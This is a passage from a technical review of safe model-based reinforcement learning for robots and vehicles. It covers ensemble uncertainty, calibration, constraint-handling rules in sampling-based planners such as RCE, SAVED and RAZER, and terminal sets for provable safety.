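$$\ell'=\ell_{\max}-\text{softplus}(\ell_{\max}-\ell),\qquad \ell''=\ell_{\min}+\text{softplus}(\ell'-\ell_{\min}),$$

and uses $e^{\ell''}$ as the variance. With limits of 0.0001 and 0.04 on the variance, a raw output of 5 gives 0.04 instead of 148, and a raw output of −20 gives 0.0001 instead of 0.000000002. Values well inside the limits barely change. A small penalty during training keeps the limits themselves from drifting beyond the range in the data.

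Chua and colleagues found that bounding the predicted variance helped significantly, but the bounds add no information about unfamiliar states. On ice the vehicle has never driven on, a network can still output any variance within the limits, including the smallest. If the vehicle's motion on the ice is more erratic than anything in the training data, the upper limit forces the network to underestimate the variance.

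The variance can also collapse on familiar states if the loss is wrong. Singh examined RWM-U, a method that trains a robot's policy inside a learned model and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the ensemble disagrees. RWM-U bounds its variances as PETS does but uses a different loss. It samples a prediction from the network's Gaussian and squares the distance to the true outcome $y$. On average, this equals

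$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the robot is. Training therefore pushes the variance toward zero. RWM-U's policy doesn't use these variances, only the disagreement, but a designer who copied the model and relied on them for a safety margin would get almost no margin.

### Errors that all the networks share

Five networks offer strong protection only if they make different mistakes. If each has a 0.3 probability of missing a hazard and their errors are independent, all five miss it with probability $0.3^5\approx 0.002$. If their errors are fully correlated, that probability is 0.3, the same as for a single network.

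Even a little correlation between the networks' errors makes it much more likely that all of them miss a hazard. Suppose each of five networks misses the hazard with probability 0.3. If their errors were always independent, all five would miss it with probability $0.3^5\approx0.0024$. If they instead succeed or fail together in 10% of situations and err independently in the rest, that probability rises to $0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.0024\approx0.032$, about 13 times as high.

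Bootstrapping makes the networks' training sets differ, but it can't supply data that nobody recorded. If only one transition crossed a slick patch, each resampled set has a 37% chance of omitting it and all five omit it with a probability of only 0.7%, but if no transition crossed the patch, all five sets will lack it. The networks also share their inputs, so if the state doesn't include whether the floor is wet, none of them can tell wet from dry. And if the floor changes after the vehicle records its data, all five can agree on predictions that are out of date.

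RWM-U's five members also share a *trunk*, the part of the network that processes the robot's recent history, and separate only near the output. Singh points out that they can disagree only about information that the trunk carries. If the trunk discards the first signs of a slip, none of the five predictions can reflect them. PETS avoids this particular problem by training five complete networks.

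### How planning seeks out the model's mistakes

A planner looks for the highest predicted reward, and a prediction can be high either because the plan is good or because the model is wrong. Suppose 500 plans are all truly worth 100 points, and the model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 130 on average, and the planner will choose that plan only because of its error. CEM can make this worse because it draws the next round of plans from around the top scorers.

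If the errors of five networks are independent, averaging over the networks lowers the standard deviation of the error to about 4.5 and the highest score to about 114. Averaging does not reduce errors that the networks share.

The same selection can steer the vehicle into a hazard. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a clear passage through the hazard for 1% of plans, so that it looks 99% accurate in a test on random plans. Among 500 candidates, there is still a 99% chance that at least one contains the mistake, and that plan is likely to be selected because a shortcut through the hazard tends to earn the most reward. The model can therefore be much less accurate on the plans that the vehicle executes than on recorded data.

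PETS does eventually learn from such a mistake, but on a real floor the lesson costs a collision.

An ensemble can block some of these plans before the vehicle drives them. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds planning with a learned model to an already trained policy. Its method cuts a simulated trajectory short when the largest distance between any two networks' predictions exceeds a threshold. For the five means above, this distance is 1.1 m, because the two furthest apart are 0.9 m and 2.0 m. Without the cut-off, the method performed worse than the original policy, which the paper attributes to exploitation of the model's errors.

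*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise restricts simulated trajectories to states and actions where its ensemble is sufficiently certain, and a planner can also include ensemble disagreement in its safety constraint. All of these filters catch only the mistakes on which the networks disagree. A plan that relies on a mistake all the networks share can still pass the filter, and the planner will choose it if it scores highest.

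### Calibration tests

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often things happen, so that its 90% intervals contain the true outcome 90% of the time. A calibrated model can still be dangerously wrong. Suppose the wheels slip on half of all steps on gravel, which covers a fifth of the floor, and never slip elsewhere. A model that predicts a 10% chance of slipping everywhere is calibrated on average, but it predicts only a fifth of the true risk on gravel. A useful model must also be *sharp*, meaning its predictions are as definite as the data allow.

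In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues added a step that corrects the predictions of a PETS-type ensemble without changing its networks. After each trial, they compared the model's predictions with outcomes from data kept out of training. For example, if the true position falls below the predicted 90th percentile only 75% of the time, the correction relabels that point as the 75th percentile and moves the 90th higher.

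Malik and colleagues tested the corrected ensemble on cartpole, pusher and half-cheetah, averaging over 10 trials. It did at least as well as the uncorrected version on all three tasks. On half-cheetah, it came close to the best achievable reward after about 180,000 steps, and they report that it needed 50% fewer samples than the previous leading approach. Their curves, like the original PETS curves, show only the highest reward so far.

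A second test used sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A planner ordered stock for the 100 best-selling items, using a dropout network instead of an ensemble to predict demand. Its reward was minus the sum of wasted stock and unmet demand. Recalibration raised the reward from −20,506 to −16,793, an 18% improvement, although the paper's text gives 14%. Without recalibration, the planner had too little stock, with shortages equal to 5.4% of units shipped and 1.0% waste. Recalibration reduced shortages to 2.8% but increased waste to 2.2%.

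Although these tests measured reward rather than safety, Malik and colleagues note that an agent is more likely to enter a failure state if its model's 90% interval lies in a safe area but is miscalibrated. They also acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can still work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

A model that is calibrated for one step may not be calibrated over a whole plan, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Shahid and Fleming (2025) describe *HopCast* as the first work to compare the calibration errors of different methods for propagating uncertainty. Their alternative predicts a single deterministic trajectory and stores past errors. At each step, it retrieves errors from situations with a similar starting state, predicted current state and elapsed time, and uses their quantiles to set the prediction interval.

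Shahid and Fleming report that their model had lower calibration errors than the ensemble methods across several simulated systems, and that a planner performed better on multiple control tasks when it used their model instead of the ensemble. But a memory of past errors is a poor guide to unfamiliar situations, where a safety planner most needs a warning.

A planner might want an ensemble to rank its errors and to predict their size, and Singh tested these separately. The test mainly used the ensemble that RWM-U's developers had released, with ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the ensemble's disagreement ranked its errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. But the true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated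 Gaussian. If the errors were Gaussian, the predicted standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

Much of the shortfall came from how RWM-U simulates trajectories. At every step, it gives all five networks the same input, their average prediction from the step before, so their differences never accumulate. In the earlier example with predicted sideways drifts of −2 to 2 cm per step, the spread at step 25 would be 1.4 cm with this procedure and 35 cm with TS∞. When Singh fed each network its own predictions, as TS∞ does, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. That is still less than half of what it should be, and even after one step, the errors were larger than the spread implied.

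PETS might do better, since its networks share no trunk and its particles include both the predicted noise and the disagreement. Singh tested one robot, one gait and one small dataset, and trained no policy, so the effect on behaviour is unknown. RWM-U is also not presented as producing calibrated intervals. It subtracts the weighted disagreement from the reward. A larger weight can make up for a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but a safety limit in centimetres has no such weight unless the designer adds one.

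For each forecast length, Singh chose a factor that corrected an ensemble's spread on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. For the released ensemble, this restored the coverage of one-standard-deviation intervals but not of two-standard-deviation intervals, which are the ones that matter for a 5% chance constraint. Results were mixed on recordings that were not used to train the model.

*UNIQ* uses a related technique, *conformal* calibration, to correct the scale of an ensemble's disagreement in a method that has no dynamics model. Conformal calibration measures errors on held-out data in units of the predicted spread. If 95% of them are smaller than eight times the spread, the designer uses eight times the spread as the margin. This margin is guaranteed to cover about 95% of new errors only if new situations resemble the held-out ones, and a planner that searches for unusually high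 scores can easily break that condition.

### Dropout, forced diversity and Gaussian processes

Dropout produces many predictions from a single network by randomly switching off some of its units for each one. The spread of the predictions serves as the epistemic uncertainty. This takes less computation than training five networks, but Huang, Cui and colleagues (*Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) warn that the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate and the size of the network. In a single layer with fixed weights, raising the rate from 10% to 50% multiplies the variance by nine, even though the data have not changed. Dropout can also add uncertainty where data are plentiful.

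Huang and colleagues combine dropout with an ensemble in a method called DPETS. At the start of each episode, DPETS fixes a limited set of dropout patterns and draws only from these, which makes the predictions more stable. Its loss also penalises errors over two consecutive steps. They report that DPETS achieved more than twice the average reward of related model-based methods on a real robot arm.

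DPETS also filters aleatoric noise out of its simulated trajectories, because accumulated noise can hide the differences between plans. This may improve reward, but it is risky for safety. If slipping wheels can carry the vehicle 30 cm off course, some particles should drift that far.

A designer can also keep the ensemble and train its members to differ. In *UDUC*, Zhang, Hoffman and Boedecker (2024) train each network to predict the recorded next state while assigning less probability to the other networks' predictions. They trained policies on simulated walking robots and tested them on robots with different limb lengths, friction or joint damping. Policies trained with UDUC were more robust than the alternatives in most tests, although the walker learned more slowly at first.

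Diversity produced by a training loss isn't the same as measured uncertainty. In a cart-pole example, nine models had to estimate a pole's mass and length from data in which both were fixed. Under the UDUC loss, some of them settled on masses around eight times the true value. Nothing in the data indicated such a heavy pole, so the spread came from the loss. That spread prepares a controller for a range of poles, but a designer can't read it as the probability that the pole is heavy.

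Gaussian processes handle unfamiliar inputs most predictably. They use a *kernel*, a function that specifies how similar the outcomes at two points should be, given the distance between them. With one noise-free observation, a prior variance of 1 and a common kernel with a length scale of 1 m, the variance at distance $d$ metres is $1-e^{-d^2}$. It is 0 at the observation, 0.22 half a metre away, 0.63 at one metre and 0.98 at two. The kernel itself makes uncertainty rise with distance, whereas an ensemble relies on its networks extrapolating differently.

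That rise in variance is only as trustworthy as the kernel. Smooth kernels suit gradual changes and do poorly with sudden ones, such as a wheel striking a kerb. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the observations are, so a surprising outcome does not raise it. Computation grows with the cube of the amount of data, so ten times as much driving data requires about a thousand times as much computation.

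Gaussian processes remain important to safety research because they make proofs easier. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes a calibrated model, meaning that with high probability the model's error is everywhere at most a stated multiple of its predicted uncertainty. The assumption holds for a Gaussian process if the true dynamics belong to the family of functions its kernel describes and the designer can bound their complexity. For neural networks, the paper suggests recalibrating the one-step predictions.

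## How can a sampling-based planner be made to respect constraints?

CEM ranks candidate plans only by their average predicted reward. To respect a constraint, the planner also needs a predicted cost for each plan and a rule for what to do when the networks predict different costs for the same plan.

### Four rules and two plans

Suppose five networks each simulate two candidate plans for the vehicle. Plan A passes close to the hazard and earns a reward of 10, but one network predicts that the vehicle will spend one step inside it. Plan B takes a wider route and earns 7, and no network predicts a violation. If each network counts equally, plan A has an expected cost of 0.2 and a 20% chance of violation.

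Planners use four main rules to choose between such plans:

- A penalty subtracts the expected cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. With a weight of 10, plan A scores $10-10\times0.2=8$ and beats plan B. With a weight of 20, it scores 6 and loses.
- An expected-cost limit discards every plan whose average predicted cost is too high, then picks the highest reward among the rest. A limit of 0.5 lets plan A through.
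- A chance constraint discards a plan if too large a share of its simulated futures contains a violation. A limit of 25% also lets plan A through.
- A worst-case rule discards a plan if any network predicts a violation, which leaves only plan B.

The choice can change if plan A's predicted violation lasts five steps instead of one, or if the designer doubles all the rewards.

| Rule | Original plans | Violation lasts 5 steps | All rewards doubled |
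|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 10 | A | B | A |
| Penalty, weight 20 | B | B | A |
| Expected cost ≤ 0.5 | A | B | A |
| Chance of violation ≤ 25% | A | A | A |
| Worst case | B | B | B |

Only the penalty depends on the scale of the reward. In the original example, the planner switches to plan B once the weight exceeds 15, but if plan B earned 5 instead of 7, the weight would have to exceed 25. Choosing the weight therefore involves the same guesswork as choosing the fixed fine described earlier.

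Penalties do have some advantages. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning-based Gradient-free Model Predictive Control Based on Cross-entropy Method*, acknowledge that their penalties are technically soft constraints, but point out that a designer can give more important requirements larger weights. Penalties also let the planner rank plans even when every plan breaks some requirement. In the paper's quadrotor simulation, a second controller supplements the penalties by using a barrier function to correct unsafe actions before the quadrotor executes them.

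The other three rules can reject every candidate, so a planner that uses one of them needs a fallback.

A chance constraint also treats disagreement between networks as if it were randomness in the world. Plan A's 20% means that one network in five predicts a violation. If that network is right and the floor isn't slippery, the vehicle will enter the hazard every time it follows the plan. The worst-case rule avoids this problem, but it rejects plan A even if that network is wrong.

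With one prediction from each of five networks, the estimated chance of a violation can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so any limit below 20% is the same as the worst-case rule. The two rules differ when the planner uses many particles. More particles make the estimated chance more accurate, but they also make the worst-case rule stricter, because it rejects a plan if any particle enters the hazard. If a plan's true chance of a violation is 1%, the worst-case rule will reject it 18% of the time with 20 particles and 99% of the time with 500.

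### The robust cross-entropy method

The robust cross-entropy method (RCE; Liu et al., 2020) builds the worst-case rule into CEM. It learns the dynamics with four or five networks, depending on the robot, and trains each on 80% of the data. Unlike the networks in PETS, these predict a single next state and no variance. RCE therefore assumes the dynamics are noise-free and accounts for only the uncertainty shown by disagreement between the networks.

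For an action sequence $\mathcal{X}$ and $B$ networks, the planner computes

$$r(\mathcal{X})=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}r(s^{b}_{t+1}),\qquad c(\mathcal{X})=\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\,\max_{b}\,c(s^{b}_{t+1}),$$

where $s^b_{t+1}$ is the state that network $b$ predicts after action $a_t$. The reward is an average over the networks, while the cost at each step is the highest that any network predicts. The discount factors are $\gamma=0.98$ for reward and $\beta=0.4$ for cost.

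At every time step, RCE then searches as follows:

1. Draw 500 action sequences, each eight steps long, from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Simulate every sequence with every network, and compute its reward and cost.
3. Select the feasible sequences, which are those with no predicted violation.
4. If there are any, take the 12 with the highest reward as the elites, or all of them if there are fewer than 12. If there are none, take the 12 with the lowest cost and ignore their reward.
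5. Refit the Gaussian to the elites and repeat, for up to eight rounds or until the elites have almost no variance left.
6. Choose the elite with the highest reward and execute its first action.

When no sequence is feasible, the planner therefore searches for the one with the lowest cost, which can lead it back toward safe sequences in later rounds. However, if the last round still contains no feasible sequence, step 6 of the published algorithm oddly picks the elite with the highest reward, which might not be the one with the lowest cost.

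Liu and colleagues compared RCE with penalised CEM, which uses the same models but penalises predicted violations by subtracting a large amount from the reward. They argue that penalised CEM tends to drift toward unsafe plans near a hazard. Suppose only four of the 500 sequences are safe, and those four steer 30° to the left while the rest go roughly straight. Penalised CEM needs 12 elites, so however large the penalty, it selects the four safe sequences and eight unsafe ones. Their average is a turn of about 10°, which may not be enough to miss the hazard, and the next round samples around that turn. RCE refits to the four safe sequences alone and keeps sampling around 30°.

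Selecting only a few sequences can end the search too early. A Gaussian fitted to four sequences is likely to be narrow, and one fitted to a single sequence has no spread, so the search cannot move beyond that sequence even if a much better safe plan exists.

### Learning what counts as unsafe

The vehicle in Liu and colleagues' experiments starts with no information about where violations occur. It has to learn which states are unsafe using only the cost of 0 or 1 it receives after each step.

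RCE trains a classifier to predict whether a state violates the constraint, using LightGBM, a software package that combines many small decision trees. During planning, RCE applies the classifier to each state that the networks predict.

Unsafe examples are rare, which makes the classifier hard to train. If 16 steps out of 10,000 are violations, a classifier that labels every state safe is 99.84% accurate but detects no violations. Liu and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe states in separate buffers and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe examples used for training.

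The cap also makes the classifier more cautious where its inputs can't fully separate safe states from unsafe ones. Suppose 10 of 100 similar readings near a hazard's edge are violations. If the cap leaves only 10 of the 90 safe readings, the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and estimates a 50% risk instead of 10%.

The worst-case rule doesn't protect against errors in this classifier. RCE has several dynamics networks but only one cost classifier, and all the networks' predictions pass through it. If the classifier places the edge of a hazard 20 cm inside the real edge, a plan can enter the hazard while every network's prediction is classified as safe. The classifier is also unlikely to improve on its own, because a planner that avoids the hazard collects few new examples of it.

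A designer who knows the constraint can avoid all this by writing it as a formula. But Liu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose only input is camera images, where nobody could write a formula that identifies which images show an unsafe situation.

### What RCE achieved in Safety Gym

Liu and colleagues tested RCE on Safety Gym tasks in which a robot must reach a series of goals without entering hazard areas or touching vases. The robot is either a simple "Point" or a "Car", and level 2 of each task has more obstacles than level 1. The table gives the total violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three random seeds.

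| Task | RCE | Penalised CEM | Penalised random shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

RCE had about one-twelfth as many violations as penalised CEM on Point Goal 1 and about a third as many on Point Goal 2, where it still broke the constraint on 2.3% of steps. It earned slightly less reward than the other methods. Liu and colleagues call RCE the best method because they compare costs first and consider reward only if the costs are equal, a criterion that on its own would rank a robot that never moved first.

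The table is stronger evidence for the way RCE selects its elites than for its worst-case rule. Liu and colleagues state that the penalised planners used the same models and trajectory sampling as RCE and differed only in the optimisation, so those planners presumably had access to the worst-case costs too. They did not run RCE with average costs, which would have measured what the worst-case rule contributes. The penalised planners also discount cost by 0.98 per step, the same as reward, while RCE discounts it by 0.4. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as large but don't give its value, and a different value could change the result.

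In a normal training run, each planner collects its own data, so the learned models differ. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of the work, removed this difference on Point Goal 1 by giving the planners the same fixed dynamics model, cost model and random seed. RCE again had the lowest cost, with a comparable reward. This is better evidence that the search itself helps, but it covers only one task.

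Liu and colleagues also made learning easier than in the standard Safety Gym benchmark. They removed some noisy sensor readings and replaced the simulated lidar with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, because coordinates suit a dynamics model better. In the workshop version, they also report tuning some of the simulator's actuator settings by hand. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with other Safety Gym results.

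The paper reports a large saving in samples, but its figures are inconsistent. On Point Goal 1, the model-based planners converged after 5,000 steps, plus 5,000 random steps to collect the initial data. TRPO-Lagrangian, a model-free algorithm that adjusts its penalty for violations during training, needed 4 million steps. That is 400 times the planners' total of 10,000, but the paper's text gives the factor as 40. The workshop version doesn't repeat the claim. The paper also doesn't specify whether the violations in the table include those from the 5,000 random steps, when no planner was trying to avoid them.

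### Eight steps ahead

RCE plans only eight steps ahead, which limits how well it can handle momentum. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a plan covers 0.8 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 2 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop, but a plan at full speed reaches only 1.6 metres ahead. By the time a simulated trajectory reaches a hazard, the vehicle is already too close to stop in time.

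Slower vehicles can have the same problem. At any speed above 0.8 m/s, this vehicle can't stop before the plan ends, so a plan counts as feasible even if it leaves the vehicle just short of the hazard and still moving. For future work, Liu and colleagues suggest a cost model that measures risk over a longer horizon. Another remedy is to require every plan to end in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe.

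The cost discount of 0.4 adds to the short-sightedness only when no plan is feasible. The fallback then favors plans that postpone violations, even if this means more of them. A violation on the first step counts as 1, on the second as 0.4, and on the eighth as $0.4^7\approx0.0016$. A plan that is safe on the first step and then spends the other seven inside the hazard has a total cost of 0.67, so it ranks above a plan that enters the hazard on the first step and then leaves, whose total cost is 1.

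There are still reasons to discount heavily, since predictions become less reliable further ahead and the vehicle replans before it reaches the later steps. If the vehicle is already inside the hazard, the discounted cost still favours the quickest way out. Discounting doesn't change which plans count as feasible, because a plan has zero cost only if no network predicts a violation, whether or not the cost is discounted.

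### SAVED and constraints that tolerate some risk

Some tasks are so tightly constrained that a planner which rejects every risky plan will hardly move. In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) wanted a surgical robot to learn to tie a knot faster while keeping its arm within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths. They used a chance constraint so they could choose how much risk to accept.

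SAVED builds on PETS, using five probabilistic networks, TS∞ and CEM. It simulates each action sequence several times and discards the sequence if more than $100(1-\beta)\%$ of the simulations violate the constraint. At $\beta=0.8$, it accepts violations in up to 20% of simulations, so plan A would barely pass. At $\beta=1$, it rejects a plan if any simulation violates the constraint.

The user gives SAVED a function that checks whether a state is allowed, so SAVED doesn't have to learn the constraint, and only its predictions of the robot's motion can be wrong. The user also supplies slow demonstrations that satisfy the constraint. SAVED uses these to learn a value function that estimates how much longer the task will take after a plan ends. It also requires each plan to end near a state from which the robot has previously finished the task.

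For the knot-tying task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used $\beta=0.8$, a 10-step horizon and 100 demonstrations that averaged about 34 steps. The robot succeeded in more than 75% of its 50 training attempts, which took about an hour, and occasionally violated constraints. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials, in 21.9 steps on average. A result on a real robot carries more weight than another simulated one, but this robot repeated one task from nearly the same starting position, and a hand-written program controlled its second arm.

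The experiments also show that adding a constraint check to PETS isn't enough. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave a version of PETS the same demonstrations and check, with $\beta=1$. On the knot, it rarely violated the constraint but almost never succeeded. When the robot had to trace a figure eight within a similar 1 cm tube, PETS violated the constraint on nearly every attempt.

Their explanation is that PETS had no value function and needed a 30-step plan to reach the goal, and CEM was unlikely to find a plan that long that stayed inside the tube. Suppose a randomly sampled plan has an 80% chance of staying inside on each step. About 11% of 10-step plans would then stay inside throughout, or roughly 54 out of 500 candidates. Only 0.12% of 30-step plans would, which is fewer than one in 500 on average. A planner can therefore violate a constraint because its search finds no plan that satisfies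 it.

In simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, SAVED used $\beta=1$ and never violated the constraints in three runs of each task. Lowering $\beta$ on one of these tasks caused many more collisions, and at $\beta=0$ most runs ended in collision or failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues still found some tolerance useful on the real robot because the tube was narrow.

The user's tolerance applies to each plan, and an episode contains many plans. Suppose every 25-step stretch of driving carries the full 5% risk the planner allows. A 200-step episode contains eight such stretches, so the chance of at least one violation is $1-0.95^8\approx34\%$. A designer who wants a 5% limit for the whole episode has to set a much lower limit for each plan.

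The percentage is also only an estimate. With 20 simulations and a 5% limit, a plan passes if at most one contains a violation. A plan whose true risk is 15% still has an 18% chance of passing, and CEM tends to select such plans for the same reason it selects plans with model errors.

### Two uncertainties with opposite signs

SAVED counts a violation the same way whether it comes from noise (aleatoric uncertainty) or from a network that lacks data (epistemic uncertainty). Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mind the Uncertainty* that a planner should treat the two differently. Their planner, RAZER, avoids aleatoric uncertainty and seeks out epistemic uncertainty to collect data.

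Written in terms of reward, RAZER gives each plan the score

$$\text{score}=\text{average reward}-w_A\sum_{\tau}\sigma^{A}_{\tau}+w_E\sum_{\tau}\sigma^{E}_{\tau}-w_S\,N_\delta .$$

Here $\sigma^A_\tau$ is the aleatoric standard deviation at step $\tau$ of the plan, and $\sigma^E_\tau$ measures the networks' disagreement. $N_\delta$ is the number of steps at which the estimated probability of a violation exceeds $\delta$, and $w_S$ is a very large weight.

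Suppose two routes earn the same reward. The route over gravel has 10 cm of aleatoric and 1 cm of epistemic uncertainty per step, and the route through an unexplored corner has 1 cm of aleatoric and 10 cm of epistemic. If RAZER subtracts 1 point per centimetre of aleatoric uncertainty and adds 1 point per centimetre of epistemic uncertainty, the gravel route loses a net 9 points per step and the corner route gains 9. RAZER therefore chooses the corner, and the bonus fades once it has collected enough data there.

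RAZER simulates noise-free paths from the average predictions, alongside the usual random particles. It compares the networks' outputs along the noise-free paths to measure disagreement without mixing in noise.

It estimates the probability of a violation by fitting a Gaussian to the particles at each step and calculating how much of it lies inside the hazard, which must be a rectangular box. This can detect risks too small to find by counting the particles inside the hazard. If the particles are centred 40 cm from the hazard with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the Gaussian gives a 2.3% risk even if none of the 20 particles enters. But a single Gaussian can understate the risk when one network disagrees with the rest, as the earlier example with five distance predictions showed.

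The limit also applies to each step separately. A 30-step plan with a 2% risk at every step passes a 5% limit, although the total risk would be 45% if the steps were independent.

Vlastelica and colleagues tested RAZER in a small maze where an agent has to cross lava by one of three bridges. The longest bridge has walls, a shorter one has no walls, and sudden strong winds blow across the shortest. A PETS-style planner, which compares only average outcomes, sometimes tried the windy bridge and succeeded in 58% of 50 runs. With the same model and a penalty on aleatoric uncertainty, RAZER succeeded in up to 96%. A very large penalty made the agent so cautious that it moved slowly and earned less reward. The experiment supports the use of this penalty but doesn't test the limit on violation probability.

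In one test of RAZER, a half-cheetah had to stay below a low ceiling while its actions became noisy at high speed. RAZER learned its model from scratch and exceeded the height limit much less often than a PETS-style planner that received the same penalty for predicted violations. It also kept a four-legged robot away from a fragile object almost all the time, though the robot moved slightly less accurately.

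In the four-legged and robot-arm tasks, however, the planner used copies of the true noisy simulator instead of the learned networks. The results show that the planner can use a correct description of the noise, but not whether an ensemble would supply one.

The bonus for epistemic uncertainty is also risky for a vehicle that learns on a real floor, because it steers the vehicle toward places where its estimates of danger are least reliable, and those estimates are its only safeguard. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) instead penalised plans with high epistemic uncertainty. The agent stayed in familiar regions without any explicit constraint, but earned less reward.

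A vehicle training in a simulator or on a padded floor can explore unfamiliar places with little risk. Once a collision would do real damage, penalizing unfamiliar places is safer, although a vehicle that always avoids them may never discover a safe shortcut.

### Planners from 2025 and 2026

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) introduces SPOWL, a planner that learns both the dynamics and the cost, and changes its expected-cost limit during training. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov designed it as an alternative to the 2018 constrained cross-entropy method, which keeps only plans whose predicted cost is below a fixed threshold. They argue that a fixed threshold is hard to choose because it must be high enough to allow early exploration and low enough to make the final behaviour safe. The older method also assumes that the predicted costs are correct.

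SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2 and trains a separate safe policy alongside the planner. At each step, it simulates what this policy would do and averages the predicted reward and cost. It keeps only the plans that do at least as well as the policy on both measures, and if there are none, it uses the policy's own plans. Finally, it executes the planned action only if its estimated reward is no lower, and its estimated cost no higher, than those of the policy's action.

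The threshold therefore tightens only as the policy becomes safer. If the policy's simulated trajectories average a cost of 3 early in training, SPOWL accepts a plan with a cost of 2. Once the policy's average falls to 0.2, SPOWL rejects the same plan.

SPOWL also addresses two of RCE's weaknesses. It learns several cost models and uses the highest prediction at each step, so one model's underestimate can't make a plan look safe. It also adds a learned estimate of the total cost after the plan ends, which can reveal a hazard the vehicle is approaching too fast. That estimate averages several networks, so it is less cautious than the step-by-step costs. Latyshev and colleagues report near-zero violations across a range of tasks in Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym.

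PECTS (2026) stays closer to PETS and rejects a plan if even one particle fails the safety check. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains an ensemble to predict the next state and reward, and a separate network to learn a barrier function, used here as a graded measure of how safe each state is.

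The labels for this safety network come from a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to nearby obstacles, and a program that checks which positions around the robot would cause a collision. The robot therefore learns that a position is unsafe without going there, whereas RCE has to enter hazards to collect its unsafe examples. This works for solid obstacles but wouldn't reveal a hazard that the lidar can't detect, such as an icy patch.

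PECTS also repairs long plans that fail the check partway through. If a 25-step plan fails at step 6, the planner replaces the actions up to that point with the opening actions of another plan that is still safe, keeps the remaining actions and continues the simulation. A planner that discarded the whole plan might have few candidates left by the end, as in the figure-eight task.

If every plan fails at the same step, PECTS restarts the search. After five failed attempts, it enters a recovery mode that ignores reward and looks for the actions with the largest safety margins, giving more weight to the nearest steps. PECTS uses a graded measure of safety rather than RCE's labels of 0 and 1, so the planner can distinguish a state just inside the hazard from one in the middle.

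In normal operation, PECTS executes the first action of one simulated sequence, whereas MPPI typically averages several. Kaypak and colleagues point out that an average of safe plans may be unsafe. If one plan takes the vehicle to the left of a hazard and another to the right, their average takes it into the hazard. They report that PECTS outperformed its baselines in simulations with three types of vehicle.

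*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers further support for considering each model separately. Its method, which uses the worst-case rule mentioned earlier, satisfied the constraint in every training episode of the reported experiments. MBPO, which uses an ensemble but adds no caution for uncertainty, violated the cost limit on some tasks. In the version with neural networks, the agent started with a dynamics model already trained on previously recorded data.

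## Which safety guarantees can be proved, and on what assumptions?

A planner that checks only eight steps, as RCE does, can accept a plan that leaves the vehicle with no safe action. The vehicle in the earlier example travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and acts every 0.1 seconds. If it starts 3 m from the hazard, eight steps at full speed leave it 1.4 m away, but it needs 2 m to stop.

A guarantee therefore has to cover what happens after the last planned step, and data alone can't provide that guarantee. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* that, without further assumptions, it is generally impossible to design a controller that always satisfies its constraints. Every proof below depends on something the designer knows before learning starts.

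### A safe place for every plan to end

The standard remedy in control theory is a *terminal set*, a set of states from which a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The planner accepts only plans that end in this set.

For the vehicle, the backup controller can simply brake. If $x$ is the distance to the hazard and $v$ is the speed, the terminal set contains every state in which the vehicle can still stop in time:

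$$x\ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

Full braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a vehicle that starts in this set stays in it until it stops.

The full-speed plan ends 1.4 m from the hazard, but the stopping distance is 2 m, so the planner now rejects it. A plan with five steps at full speed and then three of braking ends 1.445 m from the hazard at 1.7 m/s. The stopping distance at that speed is also 1.445 m, so this plan just passes.

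After the vehicle executes the first action, the planner can form another acceptable plan by keeping the seven remaining actions and adding one more step of braking. This property is called *recursive feasibility*. If a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, and therefore at every step after that.

The argument assumes that the vehicle does what the model predicts. If a damp floor reduces its braking to 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. If it starts braking 2 m from the hazard, it enters the hazard at about 0.9 m/s, even though every plan ended in the terminal set. A planner with a learned model therefore also needs a limit on how wrong its predictions can be.

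### Confidence regions from a Gaussian process

Koller and colleagues' method, SafeMPC, combines a terminal set with such a limit. It starts from a rough model $f_0$, which might come from basic physics, and learns that model's error $g$ with a Gaussian process:

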